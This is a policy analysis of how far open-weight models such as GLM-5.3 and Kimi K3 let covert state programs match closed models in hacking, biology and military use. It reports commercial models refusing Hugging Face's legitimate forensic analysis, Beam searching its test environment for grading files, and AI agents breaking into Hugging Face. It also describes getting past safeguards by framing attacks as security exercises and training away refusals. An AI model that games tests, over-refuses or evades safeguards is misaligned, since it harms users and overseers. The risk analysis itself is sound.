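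Some cyberattacks require more advanced capabilities than others have, and some do not. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. It relied on an attack tool that a group of hackers had taken from the NSA and put online, and on a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Whoever wrote WannaCry didn't need to be ahead of anyone because enough computers still lacked the fix. Unpatched computers are usually plentiful, and most cyberattacks target known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

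### Attacks on Firefox at $1,000 each

Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser in the public source code before users receive them. During that interval, known as the patch gap, anyone who understands a fix can work out the flaw in the version people are still using. Writing an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, used to require a lot of time and expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe testing, with colleagues at Epoch AI, whether the open model GLM-5.3 could do all of this alone.

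The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on that version's release day, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone. To succeed, it had to build a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

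GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. A newcomer would also have to pay some of that, but the amount would be very small for a state.

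Each version was current for just under a week on average, so an attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would have had four or five days to use it, and longer against people who update late. This is a relative harm, since the attacker has to act before the defender does, but the time available depends on Mozilla's release schedule and has little to do with who owns the better model.

The result has limits. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, and none worked. Their attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attacks should be harder. Stealing files also gives an attacker less than taking over a computer, although stolen passwords and login cookies can let the attacker into the victim's accounts. And because the tests were offline,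 the attacker never had to lure anyone to the page or avoid notice.

Other features of the study probably make open models look weaker than they are. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated hacker, but a state's experts could guide the model much better. They also thought Kimi K3.1 Pro, due for release a few days later, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

### How open models compare with the restricted ones

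Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and released it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic later tested whether the model could turn published patches into exploits, much as Epoch AI did with GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 exploits that gave full control of the machine from 21 Windows patches, even though Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code.

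These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted successes per patch, whereas GLM-5.3 could choose the patches that looked most promising and needed only one working attack per version. But GLM-5.3 was doing the same kind of work within months of Mythos Preview's announcement, and anyone could download it.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that the models Anthropic had worried about "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their judgement deserves some caution. Still, Ament and colleagues met no refusals after describing the task as a security exercise, which any real attacker could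 do too.

Governments have also tested the leading Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 short hacking tasks, which range from ones suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience to ones suited to experts with ten years or more. On these tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a long attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 was only level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks.

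In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the strongest American models, which they tested with safeguards switched off (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table also includes Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 is a later version of Anthropic's restricted model.

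| Test | Source | Open models | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | UK AISI / CAISI | GLM-5.2: 11; Kimi K3: 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed all 32 steps | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Browser flaws turned into the most serious kind of exploit | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Score for building exploits (ExploitBench) | eWeek | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
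| Score for finding flaws (CyberGym) | eWeek | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |

Open models seem to be nearly as good as closed ones at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. This matters because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw without a working exploit. But open models are improving quickly at exploitation. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%. If Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 is right, the best open score rose by more than 20 points in a few weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

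GLM-5.3 made these gains on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so an agreement that mainly limits large training runs might not prevent similar gains.

Even GLM-5.3 usually fails at long attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. The result is consistent with the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured in hacking ability generally, and it suggests that a program at parity could not rely on its model alone against a difficult target.

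### What defenders can do with a head start

A lag of six months helps only if defenders use the time. In the optimistic case, whoever has the stronger model finds and fixes the flaws before an open model of similar strength is available. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla, one of the most enthusiastic users, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2026) that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

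Epoch AI's study of Firefox is a hard test of that hope, because few programs had received as much help from Mythos Preview. Six months later, GLM-5.3 broke every version of Firefox it tried, using a flaw in the newest ones that Mozilla had apparently missed. Mozilla's fixes may even have helped GLM-5.3, since every published fix points attackers to a flaw, and finding bugs faster means publishing more fixes.

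Software makers can avoid much of this problem simply by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and by shipping them sooner, as Ament and colleagues advise. Neither measure requires a better model than the attacker has. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week.

Most organisations can't move that fast, because they have to test a patch first in case it crashes something, and installing it may mean shutting a system down. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, partly to protect people who update slowly. Attackers can be much quicker. Digital Today reports that they were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in a program called Marimo in under ten hours. A head start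 doesn't help with equipment whose maker no longer issues patches.

Attackers can also choose among many targets. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one attempt out of ten. If it did as well against real networks of that kind, an attacker who tried a hundred would take over about ten. The real rate would probably be lower, because the simulation has nobody watching, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built attack route, and the model starts with access to the network. But attackers could afford many failures, since AISI estimates that a full-length run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it resembles.

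An agreement that stopped AI development would gradually help the defenders of well-maintained software. They could keep searching it for flaws with the strongest existing models, so an attacker using GLM-5.3 would find fewer and fewer. But new code would introduce new flaws, and neglected systems would stay just as exposed. A covert program at parity with open models could therefore continue for years to do harm that requires only a fixed level of capability, but it would increasingly need a better model than the defenders had to threaten well-maintained systems.

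### What a state with its own hackers gains

Open models help people with few skills the most. A major state already employs people who can do what GLM-5.3 does. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers without any such model can find many of the same bugs as Mythos. The makers of Flame, the spy software from 2012, carried out a sophisticated attack on Microsoft's certificates without AI.

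An open model mainly lets the state attack more targets. Anthropic notes that people who can work backwards from a patch to the flaw used to be scarce, and that capable models have largely removed this bottleneck. A state with a few hundred such experts can't assign them to every target, but it can keep them for the most valuable ones and use an open model to try thousands of others. It can also prepare attacks faster, which matters when a flaw is only useful for a week.

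A state can also use a downloaded model without any company watching what it does. Investigators who found traces of GLM-5.3 in an attack would learn little about who was responsible, because anybody could have used it. If a covert AI program attacked with a better model of its own, investigators might realise that such a model existed.

A state is also better placed than most criminals to supply what the model lacks, such as human experts who can take over where it gets stuck. A real attack involves choosing a target, getting in, staying in and avoiding detection, and the tests above leave out much of this. The models worked alone in the public tests, so the results probably understate what a state could do with the same model.

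Chips may limit the scale of attacks. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, four times as many as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow in an undeclared cluster. A state could run smaller models within the limit, but it would have to hide hardware to run many copies of the largest ones.

Researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026 used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is some evidence that open-weight models are used in real attacks, but it isn't conclusive, because an open-source agent can run on a closed model. Criminals are also interested in open models. Within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its safeguards, according to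 Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Whom does withholding a model delay?

A company that withholds its model may mostly delay other people if a capable state can already get an equivalent. Commey examines this with a welfare model, which adds up a release policy's benefits and harms and gives less weight to later ones. The welfare model has three groups: sophisticated attackers such as states, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders.

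When a company withholds its model, each group waits for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group obtains one at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth one unit of capability to the group, that chance also equals the amount release would have added to the group's expected capability by then. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give the following after one year.

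| Group | Average wait for a substitute | What release would have added after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who already has an equivalent | None | 0 |
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers with no other route | Indefinite | 1 |

On these numbers, withholding hinders defenders more than states, but it hinders opportunistic attackers most of all. The rates are invented, so the table can't show whether release is a good idea. It does show that opposing release because of states depends on different facts than opposing it because of criminals.

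In the special case where a state already has an equivalent, the state drops out of the comparison altogether. Release with safeguards is then better than restricted access when

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the released model, Δb is its other yearly benefits, and Δm is the extra yearly misuse by opportunistic attackers. ΔI is the one-time loss from an irreversible release, and multiplying it by the discount rate ρ converts it to a yearly amount. At Commey's rate of 35% a year, a one-time loss of 100 would justify withholding the model only if releasing it brought less than 35 a year in net benefit.

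Open models can help defenders. When AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models they tried first refused, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the evidence as an attack. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model they ran on their own machines. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai similarly argues for open release because small security teams and volunteer developers need these tools as much as the large organisations that closed developers select for access.

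A compromise is to give defenders the model first and release it later. This works if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the release comes after τ years, the chance of that is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the sophisticated attackers' rate. With Commey's values (μ is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes nearly five months on average), a six-month head start works 60% of the time and a head start with no end date 72%. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. By this formula a two-week head start works only 9% of the time. Doubling the speed of deployment would raise the six-month figure to 80%, so faster patching does more good than any extension of the delay.

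Commey also compares the policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards comes out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions. Widening the range raises the share for permanent restriction to 32%, and narrowing it lowers the share to 8%. Release with safeguards also depends on the safeguards deterring casual attackers, and the tests of GLM-5.3 give little reason to think its safeguards would.

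Whether an open model is enough for a covert program depends largely on the target. GLM-5.3 may be an adequate substitute for a stronger model against an old hospital system, but a poor one against a well-run ministry. So the argument that withholding is pointless applies mainly to harms that require a fixed level of capability. Withholding Mythos 5 still denies a state some capability, even if the state has every open model.

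Commey's analysis also concerns only one company's decision, and treats how quickly attackers find substitutes elsewhere as fixed. An international agreement covering all developers could make substitutes harder to find. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments could ban open models that fail safety tests, and enforce the ban through the websites and cloud companies that host them. Companies outside American jurisdiction would escape an American ban, so MacCarthy wants China to cooperate. A joint ban might keep the next dangerous model away from most criminals. It would stop a covert state program only if it applied before the weights were released, because a state needs to download them just once and has its own chips to run them on.

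## Is parity enough for biological and military uses?

Once a model is good enough, it can help an attacker build a biological weapon, mostly regardless of what AI the victims have. Military advantage more often depends on how a state's AI compares with its opponent's. In both cases a state could do a good deal without any model, so the risk depends on how much an open model adds.

### What a model adds

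*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, uses *marginal risk* to mean the danger that open models add beyond that of existing technologies, including closed models. In biology, the comparison is with books, search engines and experts a project could hire. A model that repeats what is in any university library adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

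An assessment of biological risk depends heavily on its baseline. Reflection AI, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that Beam adds no material biological risk, largely because other open models can already do as much. That is a sensible test for one company's decision, since withholding Beam would achieve little. But ten successive releases, each 5% more helpful than the last, would all pass it, and the tenth would be 63% more helpful than the model before the first. For a covert program, the better baseline is what its own scientists could do without AI.

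### How dangerous OpenAI could make its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has skilled staff and millions of dollars for chips but cannot train such a model from scratch. A modest covert program would have similar resources and limits.

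The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none of them. They then gave it more biology data and trained it to search the web. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek-R1. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

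OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even this version did not reach the company's "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The tests measured answers to questions, and nobody used the model in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models this training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get out of them.

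The study's findings on safeguards are more worrying. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology in several of the model's training datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. So neither the missing data nor the refusal training would have hindered a competent state much.

A treaty might hinder it slightly more. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, $1 million buys roughly 7×10^23 FLOP, seven times the cap on further training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen undeclared chips would need three and a half years to perform all 7×10^23 FLOP, but 10,000 would need two days. An attacker who only wanted to remove a model's refusals would need far less compute, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

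### Open models beat experts on written tests

Open models have improved since then. Reflection AI ran 13 of them three times each on four sets of SecureBio questions. The expert scores are approximate and come from biologists who could look things up but not use AI or ask colleagues.

| Subject of the test | Experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
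| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the experts on the pathogen questions, including the unmodified gpt-oss-120B, which was over a year old.

Being months behind the closed frontier may matter little for biological uses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's newest flagship, including a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". Either closed models have stopped extending their lead in biological knowledge, or the tests no longer distinguish well between strong models.

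Neither explanation establishes whether the knowledge is useful in a laboratory. To find out, researchers have to give people the models and see what they achieve with them.

### Trials with people

The trials below all tested people with little or no training in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave participants problems they could solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) asked for written attack plans, as did a small trial by Reflection AI.

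| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | AI v internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | AI and internet v internet only | 5.2% v 6.6% completed the core laboratory tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 in biology, 527 in all | With v without an unreleased model | No material improvement in biology |
| Reflection AI | 20 | Beam v Kimi K3 | Average score 0.4 v 6.6; 17 of 20 scored zero |

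AI helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks. Novices who had it outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. However, only ten people answered most of the question sets, a small group to generalise from.

In the laboratory, AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the tasks. The tasks used harmless materials to mimic the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.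 Participants with AI tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial also gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials. A novice working alone would have to obtain both, probably without attracting attention.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that many people in one task had started without a workable plan. This is a different problem from a lack of hands-on skill, which many people take this result to prove is the real barrier. The task required participants to choose the right materials on a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested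 several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started with a workable plan, so up to 41% of those people succeeded.

The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 29 may also have been more able than the other participants, so good advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. Still, repeating the trial with current models could well show a larger benefit.

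The two planning trials are weaker evidence about laboratory work, because nobody carried out the plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had experts grade the plans without knowing who had used AI. The model materially improved plans for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Amazon then trained the model further and changed its filters until it passed. That protection can hold while a company controls the model, but a state that had the weights could train much of it away.

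Reflection AI's trial had no group without AI, so it cannot measure what either model added. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier. For public safety, the outlier may matter more than the average, since an attack needs only one capable person. Ten people per group is too few to tell whether one novice in ten or one in a thousand could do as well.

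*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds the same split across the wider evidence. It reports that models help a great deal with information, but that their help with a whole weapons project is "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic", meaning newer models do not always help more.

### Why a state gains less from advice

A state can employ people who already know what a novice would ask a chatbot. It can also build laboratories, buy equipment through ordinary companies and let its staff practise for years. In Gupta and colleagues' biological scenario, a lone attacker had $7,500, so even a large effect there would be weak evidence about a government.

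An example with invented numbers shows why the comparison can still mislead. Suppose a project needs a sound plan, then materials and facilities, then enough hands-on skill. Its chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage.

| | Novice | State |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan without AI | 10% | 90% |
| Sound plan with AI | 90% | 95% |
| Materials and facilities | 5% | 90% |
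| Hands-on skill | 10% | 60% |
| Overall chance without AI | 0.05% | 48.6% |
| Overall chance with AI | 0.45% | 51.3% |

AI makes the novice nine times as likely to succeed and the state only about 6% more likely. But the state's chance of success rises by more percentage points (2.7, compared with 0.4 for the novice) because the state can act on the advice. There are many more potential novices than states, so the main biological danger of open models may come from individuals and small groups, even if a covert state program gets more use out of each answer.

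Trained scientists may also use models better than novices do. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts ask more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that the benefit may depend on what the user already knows. None of the trials above gave AI to trained scientists in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, because a state would employ such people.

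There is some evidence that such people want the help. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic described five cases in September in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic could see and block those conversations, which it could not have done with a downloaded model.

A downloaded model might also help a program that keeps its teams apart for secrecy, as the Soviet biological program did. Each team could consult the same model without finding out about the others. But the model's answers would not include what the other teams had learned in the lab unless someone wrote it down and trained the model on it.

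Better advice would barely change how other countries deal with such a state. According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by restricting information and materials, but they have to rely mostly on deterrence against a state.

### Could the hands-on limit weaken?

Scientists at SecureBio think people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) divides *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that is hard to write down, by how long it takes to acquire. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months or years, and diagnosing a kind of failure that nobody has documented takes years.

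They argue that the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills. This matters mainly for novices, since a state already has people with both kinds of skill. Materials and facilities would also remain obstacles. The trial results only partly fit the argument. Cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard, went better than forecast, but later tasks went much worse.

Automation could reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert on laboratory automation tasks, and that AI systems have planned and run physical experiments. But someone still has to build, supply and repair the automated laboratory, which again favours a state over an individual.

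Specialised biological design tools, which are models trained on proteins or genetic sequences to propose new ones, may matter more to a state than chatbots. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used such models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Experts had to choose, make and test the designs. A novice could therefore do little with such a tool, but a state laboratory might use it to attempt designs that its scientists could not have produced themselves.

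Academic groups have released many of these tools with their weights, so a covert program that used them might not be behind anyone. Because open work is the frontier here, the parity argument offers little comfort. Nobody knows how much the tools add to a real weapons program, and a state could cause a catastrophe with older methods.

### What armed forces have done with open models

Military staff have adapted open models for ordinary office and intelligence work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built ChatBIT, a tool for handling intelligence and supporting decisions, from an early version of Meta's Llama. They had added about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is very little data for AI training. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case to show that such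 terms achieve little once anyone can download the weights.

The researchers did not say whether the army ever used ChatBIT. Meta dismissed the version of Llama they used as outdated, and that version was probably about a year old when they described their tool. But a tool that sorts reports and answers questions about them is useful if it saves the staff time without making too many mistakes, even if it is no better than the enemy's. Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors, and Scale AI announced a version for military planning.

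Reuters found further Chinese examples in October 2025. Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek, and researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. These are the developers' own claims, and the speed figure does not measure accuracy. A better model could matter here because a commander's opponent may also be planning with AI.

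The best-documented use of closed models at that time was in surveillance. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher than before the war in Gaza. The military used Microsoft's services to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and could check the results against its own targeting systems. An open model a few months behind could do most of this work, because intercepted messages don't get harder to translate as models improve. Accuracy still matters a great deal, because a mistranslated message can lead to an attack on the wrong person.

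In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after news reports about mass surveillance of Palestinians. A company cannot withdraw a downloaded model that an army runs on its own computers. For many armed forces, secure access may matter more than having the newest model.

Drones depend even less on the frontier. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar found that Ukrainian developers favoured small models that run on cheap chips aboard the drone. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, largely because jamming no longer cut them off from a pilot. The largest closed models would not fit on such a drone. Combat footage for training and a supply of cheap chips would help a program more than catching up by eight months in general ability.

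Being behind matters most where an opponent can respond, as in electronic warfare, cyberattack and fast-moving operations. Even there, armies often take years to buy a new system and train people to use it, so a force that puts an open model into service within weeks may be ahead of one that spends two years approving a closed model. None of these cases shows an army gaining a decisive advantage with an open model, although an army that had would have good reason to keep it secret.

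The draft agreement would allow most of these uses on monitored chips, but a state that did not want foreign inspectors near its intelligence work would have to hide the chips.

### Loss of control lies further off

The draft agreement is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, which a program that only matches today's open models does not have. Reflection AI rates the risk of losing control of its model Beam as limited, based on whether people can still audit what a model has done, test it before release and intervene in its behaviour. The company is judging its own product, but Beam often fails at ten-step computer tasks, so it is unlikely to escape human control soon.

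Current models already show warning signs. During Reflection AI's biology tests, Beam searched its test environment for files that might show how it would be graded, though it found nothing useful. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used closed models, but if open models trail by eight to ten months, a covert program could download models of similar ability between about March and May 2027. It could then lose control of them and cause a serious accident, though people could probably still contain the damage by shutting down the computers involved.

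An agreement could therefore fail to prevent cyberattacks, surveillance and some biological misuse, and still serve its purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped countries from fighting with conventional weapons, and few people consider it a failure for that reason. Similarly, a covert program that runs GLM-5.3 for its country's army breaks the rules on chips without bringing superintelligence much closer.

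This separation could fail in two ways. A major attack with an open model could destroy the trust an agreement depends on, and the parties might then resume the race it was meant to prevent. And once open models can do AI research well, parity could become a route to superintelligence.

### "Not yet" needs a date

The laboratory trial shows how quickly reassuring evidence goes out of date. It ended in August 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Two months later, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. Anyone could then download a model that was probably better than those in the trial, but nobody had repeated the trial with it.

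Anyone who claims that open models cannot yet do something dangerous should therefore specify which models the testers used and when. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the American government track how long open models take to match closed ones, which would help turn such a claim into a forecast. For example, if a closed model first provides substantial help with a weapon in June 2027, an open one might follow between February and April 2028, which would give governments eight to ten months to prepare.

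An agreement that ended open releases would stop public models from catching up any further with closed ones, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that nobody can reverse a release that has already been made. Suppose a freeze took effect on 1 January 2028. With a lag of eight to ten months, the best open models would be roughly as capable as the closed ones of March to May 2027. A covert program could keep using those open models indefinitely, but it could not download capabilities that closed models first reached after that period.

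The date of a freeze may therefore matter more than how strictly governments enforce it. Delaying the freeze by a year would give every future covert program another year of progress, and if a dangerous ability appeared in open models during that year, no later rule could undo its release.

Even under a freeze, a program could also become able to do more harm with the same model, so a model frozen in 2028 could be more dangerous in 2033. Users could learn to get more out of it, and a covert program could train it further. Laboratory automation and biological design tools might also keep advancing, unless the agreement covered them.
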